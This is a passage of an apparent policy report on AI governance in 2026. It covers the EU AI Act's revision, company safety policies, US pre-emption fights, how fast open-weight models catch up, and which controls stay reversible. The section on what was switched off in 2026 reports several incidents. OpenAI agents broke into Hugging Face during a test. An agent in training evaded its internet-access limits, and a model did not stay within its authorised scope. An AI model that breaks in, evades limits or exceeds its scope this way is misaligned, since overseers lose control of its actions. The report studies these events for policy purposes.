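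Governments could act earlier by requiring a licence for any outdoor release, with the same conditions for ARIA's teams and private companies. Some places have banned releases instead. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after Make Sunsets launched balloons there, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed laws against releasing substances to alter the weather or sunlight. A company could still move to a country with no such law, and particles released into the stratosphere there would spread far beyond its borders.

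## AI law and company safety policies written to be revised

ARIA can set conditions only for teams that want its money. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds every company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act has no expiry date, but its drafters phased in its rules, required regular reviews and let the European Commission change some details without a new law. AI companies have written safety policies that they can revise themselves. American politicians have argued since 2025 over whether to suspend state AI laws for a fixed period.

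### The movable parts of the EU AI Act

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. The most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a regulated product. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved two of the dates:

| Duties | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date after the Omnibus |
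|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must also evaluate how well supervision works and whether the high-risk list should cover whole new areas. By 2 August 2029, it must report on the Act as a whole. It must then repeat both the evaluation and the report every four years. A review can lead only to a proposal, so the Act stays the same unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments,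 agree to amend it.

The Commission can change some provisions faster through a delegated act, a rule that it writes itself and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. One such provision is the compute threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would cross in just under twelve days. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must test it for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold as hardware and training methods improve. It can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk.

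The Commission's power to issue delegated acts lasts five years, until 2029, but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the Commission cannot use this power to change the decision to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and taken on all the duties that follow. Fully resolving this might require amending the Act.

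### Who used the power to revise

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and in July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology governance, write in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that commentators also saw the Trump administration's influence in the delay. Groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now had lobbied hard for the Act and feared losing what they had won.

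The Commission first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for some duties and August 2028 for others. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies now know when the duties will start, but the Commission can no longer start them sooner if the standards are ready early.

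So far, the companies that faced the high-risk duties have gained most from the Act's revision. They did not need Article 112, because the Omnibus was ordinary legislation. No one could base the delay on experience with the high-risk rules, which had never applied, whereas NIH had experiments to cite when it relaxed its rules on genetic engineering. People whom a faulty hiring system might one day reject are also much harder to organise than companies that already have compliance lawyers.

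The missing standards were a real problem, so lobbying does not fully explain the delay. Legislators also used the Omnibus to tighten the Act, banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. But the delay weakens the first major review. If the date in Article 112 stands, the Commission must finish its evaluation when the rules for stand-alone systems have applied for eight months and the rules for products are just starting to apply. Companies could then argue, as American space companies did, that there is too little experience to judge.

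### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can revise their own policies far more easily than the EU can amend a law. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out staged commitments using a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would have to put matching safeguards in place, and it would pause if it could not. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

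Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards it plans, and Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose.

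One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests were often too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also doubted that any company could implement the most demanding safeguards alone, and said governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It also argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and it would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models.

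The newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, which measures what AI models can do, told Time that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. Critics could also object that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, and the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge in that situation. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to pause, and none would have to while the two leaders were level.

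Other companies had kept similar flexibility. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, and a pledge that a company no longer intends to keep would mislead any government that relied on it. But the company could rewrite its own promise, which is a weakness of voluntary triggers beyond any disputes over whether the condition has been met.

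State law does little to prevent this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Winter and Bullock observe that such laws essentially make companies produce documents they were already producing voluntarily.

### Pre-emption in the United States

In the United States, a federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to Winter and Bullock, the Senate's last version of this moratorium lasted five years, exempted "generally applicable" laws and covered only states that accepted certain federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from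 the bill.

Winter and Bullock opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws because it would have put no federal rules in their place. Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023, by their count), so they thought it unlikely either to reverse the ban early or to write federal rules soon. The states would have regained their powers when the ban expired, but five years is a long time for this technology. A five-year ban passed in mid-2020, when GPT-3 was new, would have lasted until mid-2025.

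Two attempts to attach pre-emption to unrelated bills had failed by March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In the meantime the administration tried other routes, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces along with the latest bills:

| Date | Step | Effect on state AI laws |
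|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to sue states and puts some of their broadband money at risk | Laws stand unless a court strikes them down |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None |
| 4 June 2026 | A bipartisan draft bill proposes a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | None; the sponsors later split up the draft |
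| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | None while it remains a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | Members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties on developers in three areas |
| 19 November 2026 | One of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlines a revision | Would override only state laws weaker than the federal one |

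At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law pre-empting state AI laws. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan, a Democrat, may pursue legislation without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that neither a Utah legislator nor a privacy advocate at a Washington event on 1 December expected a comprehensive law within a year.

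The White House wants to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but would let them keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Industry wants one set of rules instead of many. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

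State law has changed even without federal pre-emption. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it. In Utah, a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). These states might have backed down anyway, but the threat of federal action gave their legislators a reason to hesitate.

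### Sunset and sunrise clauses for AI

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Unusually, both these duties and the draft's freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

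When the paired freeze and audits expired, companies would have wanted to renew the freeze, and supporters of regulation would have wanted to keep the audits. But if neither was renewed, the country would have had no federal audits while state legislatures were only starting again. A nationwide freeze would also have prevented the comparison between states that an experimental law needs. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that companies would use it to challenge state laws more widely in court.

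The FRONTIER Act uses time limits differently. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill gives time limits for emergency orders but no end date for the bar on state laws. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one, and could renew a final order only with a new finding. If an order expired, the suspension would end. This is a sensible protection against abuse, but it would be dangerous if officials were slow to renew an order while the risk remained.

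The bill would also let officials raise its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Officials could therefore release developers from the rules more easily than they could bring new ones in, even though falling training costs may let models below the threshold gain dangerous capabilities. The EU can raise or lower its own threshold.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make the general case for temporary AI statutes. They argue that laws written early tend to get the details wrong and then survive because companies and compliance staff come to depend on them. They therefore recommend sunset clauses, as well as sunrise clauses, which delay a law until a condition is met, such as the regulator having enough expertise to enforce it. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus worked similarly and included a final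 date for the delay. A sunrise clause needs such a date, or opponents could keep the law from ever starting by underfunding the regulator.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will use these tools much, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. They prefer to start with the common law, under which courts apply existing principles on negligence, defamation and defective products to new cases. Courts can adapt these principles without a new statute, but they usually act after someone has been harmed. That is a serious drawback for the risks in the FRONTIER Act, which include incidents with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for new systemic risks.

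An expiry date also helps only if somebody has prepared evidence for the vote on renewal. Frazier suggests that university centres for AI law could evaluate statutes beforehand. He warns that a vague expiry clause leaves companies unsure whether a law will last and how much to spend on complying with it.

### Continuous learning and radical optionality

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want revision to be a routine part of regulation instead of an event every few years. Regulators would keep gathering evidence, adjust the rules and check whether their own methods of learning worked. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. They think people who want to act now and people who want to wait both wrongly assume that society gets only one chance to write the rules.

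This is a good argument against treating every amendment of the AI Act as a defeat. But frequent revision favours large companies, which can more easily afford to take part each time than most campaign groups can. Regulators would need their own sources of evidence to avoid learning mainly from the companies they regulate.

Winter and Bullock propose building that capacity before imposing substantive rules, which they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI could bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should spend almost any amount on preparation but place very light burdens on companies.

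Developers would report risks to the government confidentially, publish information that is less sensitive, and later submit to audits. Governments would test models, protect whistleblowers, help companies secure their model weights and hire many more experts. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. In the earlier formula, they hope to raise r, the chance that a government can still act on what it learns, while keeping k, the burden of flexibility, low.

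They also recommend if-then rules, and definitions that regulators can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required a new bill. Legislators had probably added the threshold to reassure small companies, so its rigidity made that reassurance believable, though it also made the threshold a poor long-term rule.

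### Can capacity come too late?

Capacity without binding rules may not be enough. Suppose an unprepared government needs three years after the first clear warning to bring in a rule, and a prepared one needs one year. If the harm has a 30% chance of arriving within a year of the warning, a 40% chance of arriving one to three years after it, and a 30% chance of arriving later, preparation determines whether the rule comes before the harm in 40% of cases. In the 30% of cases where the harm arrives within a year, only a rule already in force could help.

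Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may stop being sufficient if serious dangers appear. Their if-then rules partly address this, because a statute passed in advance, to take effect when a specified condition is met, would remove most of the delay. The company it bound would also be unable to rewrite it, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own pledge. Somebody would still have to detect that the condition had been met, which is a good reason to build that capacity as well. But the more precisely legislators write such a statute, the more they have to predict, which Winter and Bullock hope to avoid.

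Preparation could also make binding rules seem less urgent. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines how North Carolina governs its own use of AI. State agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify the people affected. But nobody can enforce the duty to notify, and proposals that would help people challenge an AI-assisted decision are still advisory. Legislators who see the inventories and a published plan might conclude that the problem is under control. Gaikwad and colleagues call this risk "legitimacy before protection" and stress that they have not shown it occurs. The risk is relevant to radical optionality because that strategy also starts with reporting.

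Some people fear that officials with more power will use it too soon or abuse it. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

### Legal form and the life of a protection

Gaikwad and colleagues also compare different kinds of protection and conclude that legal form determines how long they last. In 2024 a White House memorandum required federal agencies to tell people when AI had affected certain decisions and to let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 removed both requirements without a vote in Congress. In Canada, protections for people subject to automated government decisions rest on a directive that the executive can amend, and a proposed AI statute lapsed in January 2025. The EU put comparable duties into legislation, which took longer to write but is harder to undo.

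The comparison uses only a few cases from outside the main set of documents, so it is only suggestive. One apparent counterexample is the requirement that federal agencies keep inventories of their AI systems, which began with a presidential order in December 2020 and survived two changes of administration. It may have lasted because Congress wrote it into law in 2022. It also imposes little on anyone outside government, so few people had a reason to attack it.

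Legal form matters less before a protection takes effect. The EU's high-risk duties were in a statute, but legislators postponed them six days before they were due to start. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act about six weeks before it was due to apply. The new version gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until a duty applies, no one has used it to win a case, and companies have not absorbed the expense of complying. A staged start therefore gives opponents their best opportunity just before each stage begins. Legislators who want a protection to last have reason to bring at least part of it into force early, so that some people already rely on it when others ask for a delay.

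## Whether frontier AI spreads too fast for rules to be reversed

The EU could postpone its high-risk rules because they had not yet taken effect, but no government can withdraw a model that people around the world have already downloaded. Whether a provisional rule for frontier AI keeps later choices open therefore depends on how and how quickly new capabilities spread.

### Published, stolen and reproduced models

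A developer can spread a capability by publishing a model's weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. The model has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that after publishing, a developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban anyone, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests beforehand, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI therefore describes the risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

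A thief could copy the same 320 gigabytes in about 43 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Theft may spread a capability less widely than publication does, because thieves have reasons to keep stolen weights to themselves. Leaks can spread it much more widely. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

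Another developer can also train an equally capable model. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, notes that frontier training still needs a great deal of capital, while running a finished model takes orders of magnitude less computing. Developers can avoid some of the expense of training through distillation, which means training a model to copy the behaviour of a stronger one. Fear of distillation is one reason the leading companies keep even their older models closed, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

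| Route | What the new holder needs | What somebody can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A download and hardware to run the model | Nothing about existing copies |
| Theft | A way into the developer's systems | Very little, since nobody can prove that the thief has kept no copy |
| Independent reproduction | Chips, data, skilled staff and money | The new developer can restrict or withdraw its model until it publishes the weights |

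### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025, so its figures do not show open models catching up.

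Epoch's method favors open models. It resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch says the true gap may be even larger, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models.

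AISI's July 2026 study covers only cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had previously measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

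The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results do not show what the models could do against a well-protected company. AISI also warns that the results do not predict how soon open models will match the big jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026. Evidence from July suggests that this jump was hard to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the leading new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in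 one of ten attempts.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months. That is longer than AISI's shortest figure, but the two organisations use different tests, so the difference does not show that the lag is growing.

All these estimates are short by the standards of legislation. The EU's Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though many companies and governments wanted the delay it introduced. If legislators wait until a closed model shows a dangerous skill, an open model may well have the same skill before their law applies. That skill may then spread to cheaper machines. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

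### The shrinking cost of a fixed capability

Compute thresholds face a further difficulty, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

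In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned whether any single rate of efficiency improvement is meaningful. Earlier work implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested individual improvements on small models and surveyed other research, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain this way. Most of the rest came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. Efficiency may therefore have improved much faster at the frontier than for small models.

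In Epoch's data, the rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls varies widely with the models compared. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 126 on Epoch's scale. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies a fall of at least 2.8-fold a year. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 147. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24, about 86 times less. Better training methods can't explain the whole difference. xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, Kimi's developer may have learned from other companies' models, and Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. But if the estimates are roughly right, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover Grok 4 but not the equally capable Kimi K2.5.

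Suppose a capability takes 10^27 FLOP today. The table shows how much compute it would take after some of the review intervals in earlier sections if the requirement fell threefold or sixfold each year.

| Time until review | An arrangement with this interval | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | NIH's amendments after 1978 | 7.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
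| 1 year | The EU's check of its lists of banned and high-risk uses | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | The 2024 renewal of Section 702 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 4 years | The EU's report on the whole AI Act | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 years | NPT review conferences | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. After five years of threefold improvement a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than five days. With sixfold improvement a year, they would need less than four hours. These figures exclude improvements in the chips.

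The five-year figure in the sixfold column is the least reliable, because it assumes that rapid progress continues down to small training runs, where Gundlach and colleagues found progress to be slowest. Even at the threefold rate, though, a rule with a fixed threshold has a problem, because a capability that at first takes a hundred times the EU's compute threshold to train would fall below it in about 4.2 years.

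Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but then it would cover many harmless models. Falcon-40B, a weak model from 2023, was trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch's table. A threshold low enough to catch the dangerous capability after five years of sixfold improvement would also cover Falcon. Regulators would have to test what models can do instead of relying on their training compute.

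GLM-5.3 shows why size can mislead. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all the improvements in post-training, the further training that follows the main run. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and its cyber skills improved faster than Z.ai had expected. A regulator who looked only at the main training run would have seen no difference between the two models.

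### What companies and governments switched off in 2026

Most frontier models run on computers that their developers control, and several events in 2026 showed how quickly such models can be withdrawn. On 12 June, Anthropic received an American export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing its two newest models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to get round the models' safeguards. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

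The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from the commerce secretary stating that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that a group of American organisations had already regained access to the more restricted Mythos 5 under a separate approval. The government had therefore stopped access and restored it in stages within three weeks. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

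Companies held back their own models too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. In August, the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training evaded limits on its internet access, OpenAI promised to stop training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

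These pauses are good evidence that stopping is technically easy, but weaker evidence that companies will stop when a regulator wants them to, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to pause and could decide when to resume.

When a company stops its own model, anyone else who has the same capability also keeps it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the government's order to Anthropic. CAISI judged its cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Fable 5 was newer and stronger, so the order still kept some capabilities out of reach. But if open models trail by four to seven months, a two-year suspension would mostly deny people the original product, since they could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

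Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Publishing weights is irreversible, but Z.ai could have cancelled the release at any point during the delay. Two weeks is a short time for such a decision, given that CAISI did not finish assessing GLM-5.2 until 22 days after its release. In October, when Z.ai could no longer withdraw GLM-5.3, Epoch reported that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

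### Chips and data centres

Governments can also tighten or relax controls on chips, whose supply is highly concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips. Inspectors can count chips much as they weigh fissile material, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

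Chip controls are far better at slowing the next large training run than at stopping people from using an existing model. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed model that got equally far. A government would have to control ordinary amounts of computing to prevent such use. Chips already sold also stay in use for years, although they lose value as newer ones appear.

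### Dependence on AI

Withdrawing a model becomes harder as people come to rely on it, even if the developer can still turn it off within minutes. Suppose withdrawal would prevent an expected harm of 50 units. In the first year, the disruption to users would cause 10 units of harm, and this doubles every year as companies build the model into their work, reaching 20, 40 and then 80. A government that would withdraw the model at any of its first three annual reviews would keep it at the fourth, even though its legal and technical powers had not changed.

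The June suspension came very early in this process. Anthropic had published its technical report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the order, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around the two models. Customers could also keep using Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes. An order to switch off every frontier model after several years of use would be a much harder test. Mythos 5's early return to selected American organisations suggests that governments would make exceptions for users they considered important, and those exceptions might grow as more of the economy relied on AI.

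Fear of withdrawal may also push users towards models that nobody can withdraw. One benefit of open weights, according to AISI, is that a provider cannot change or discontinue them. Hugging Face turned to open models in July while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards on advanced closed models had blocked the company's work after misclassifying it as an attack. A government that often suspends closed models could therefore weaken its own future control by giving customers a reason to keep copies of open ones.

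### Restrict, adapt or prepare to verify

The case for early restrictions starts from the fact that nobody can undo publication. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Closed models let companies respond to misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

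Waiting has political risks too. Wallsten describes a 2025 analysis by Steven Callander that treats regulating a new industry as a race between policymakers learning enough to act and the industry gaining enough influence to shape the rules in its favour. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, though Wallsten, like Dickinson and Frazier, also worries that premature rules become entrenched.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. They doubt that governments can stop capabilities from spreading, since the knowledge is widely available and training a given model keeps getting cheaper. They think that trying would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points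 of failure. They prefer defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and software that developers have checked for flaws. They also want policies that do little harm if predictions about AI are wrong.

The lag figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about restriction. Slow adoption is less reassuring, because a criminal group can use a tool before the rest of the economy adopts it. They can reply that defenders will use the same tools. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a July letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign the letter but also opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

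How well resilience works probably depends on the threat. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that companies can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get access to it. They think preparing in this way for an engineered virus would be much harder. The argument for withholding a model is therefore stronger if the model could help people make biological weapons than if it only finds software flaws.

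Restriction can also make resilience more effective by giving defenders time to fix flaws. Suppose defenders with access to a closed model repair 20% of the remaining serious flaws each month. If an equally capable open model arrives after four months, 41% of the flaws remain (0.8^4). If it arrives after seven months, 21% remain. The three extra months would roughly halve the flaws attackers could exploit, even though the restriction would eventually fail. This benefit depends entirely on defenders using the delay to make repairs.

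Existing policy does not always follow this logic. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary White House framework reviews the cyber risks of some closed models but apparently does not cover open ones. Officials therefore appear to be reviewing only models that developers could still withdraw. Under a Manhattan Institute proposal that would cover some open releases, American companies would get legal protection to cooperate on security in return for publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluations of the risks. The evaluations would have to come before publication because developers could not withdraw an open model after a bad result.

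As a third approach, Fist and colleagues propose developing ways to check compliance so that governments can impose limits later. They were responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. Fist and colleagues find the risks plausible but poorly understood, so they do not recommend a slowdown now. Instead, officials would define which kinds of automated research are dangerous. Companies that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing capabilities.

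Such limits would need verification, a way for an outsider to check what a company or country is doing with its chips. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology. Their proposal includes hardware for testing the technology, prizes and a data centre whose activity others could fully verify. They also suggest using the American dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Like Winter and Bullock's radical optionality, these steps would build capacity without restricting anyone yet.

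Verification works best while dangerous research needs large data centres. As compute requirements fall, developers may eventually reach a given capability at sites too small for inspectors to find. Governments would also need to agree on what would trigger the limits before they knew who would benefit. Spending on verification would still be useful if the risks turned out to be small, since companies could use some of the same methods to prove how they had handled a customer's data.

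### Which controls stay reversible

The chance of revision, r, differs greatly between these controls. The earlier guesses were that officials notice an error in time with probability 0.8 and agree on a response with probability 0.6. If the developer can withdraw a closed model 95% of the time, r is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.46. If the chance of recalling published weights is 1%, r is about 0.005. In the earlier example, r had to exceed 0.125 even when the drawbacks of flexibility were small, so a provisional rule is easily worthwhile for the closed model but nearly useless for the published one.

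Governments can also reverse decisions about future chip sales, and about frontier training runs while these still need large data centres. For a fixed capability, r falls each year as training gets cheaper, so a review after one year is far more useful than one after five. Dependence also lowers r by making agreement on withdrawal less likely.

A ban on publishing a model's weights is easier to reverse than permission to publish them. If a government bans release for a year, it loses a year of the benefits but can still allow release later. Once the weights are published, letting the permission expire does not restore the earlier position, so reviewers need to finish their work before release.

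One country's ban may not be enough to keep the choice open. Suppose five developers in different countries could each publish an equally capable model, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so within a year. The chance that none does is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If one government stops its own developer, the chance rises only to 0.8^4, or about 41%. All five governments would have to stop their developers to guarantee that the choice is still open at the end of the year.

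## Proposals for an interim AGI project and short renewable pauses

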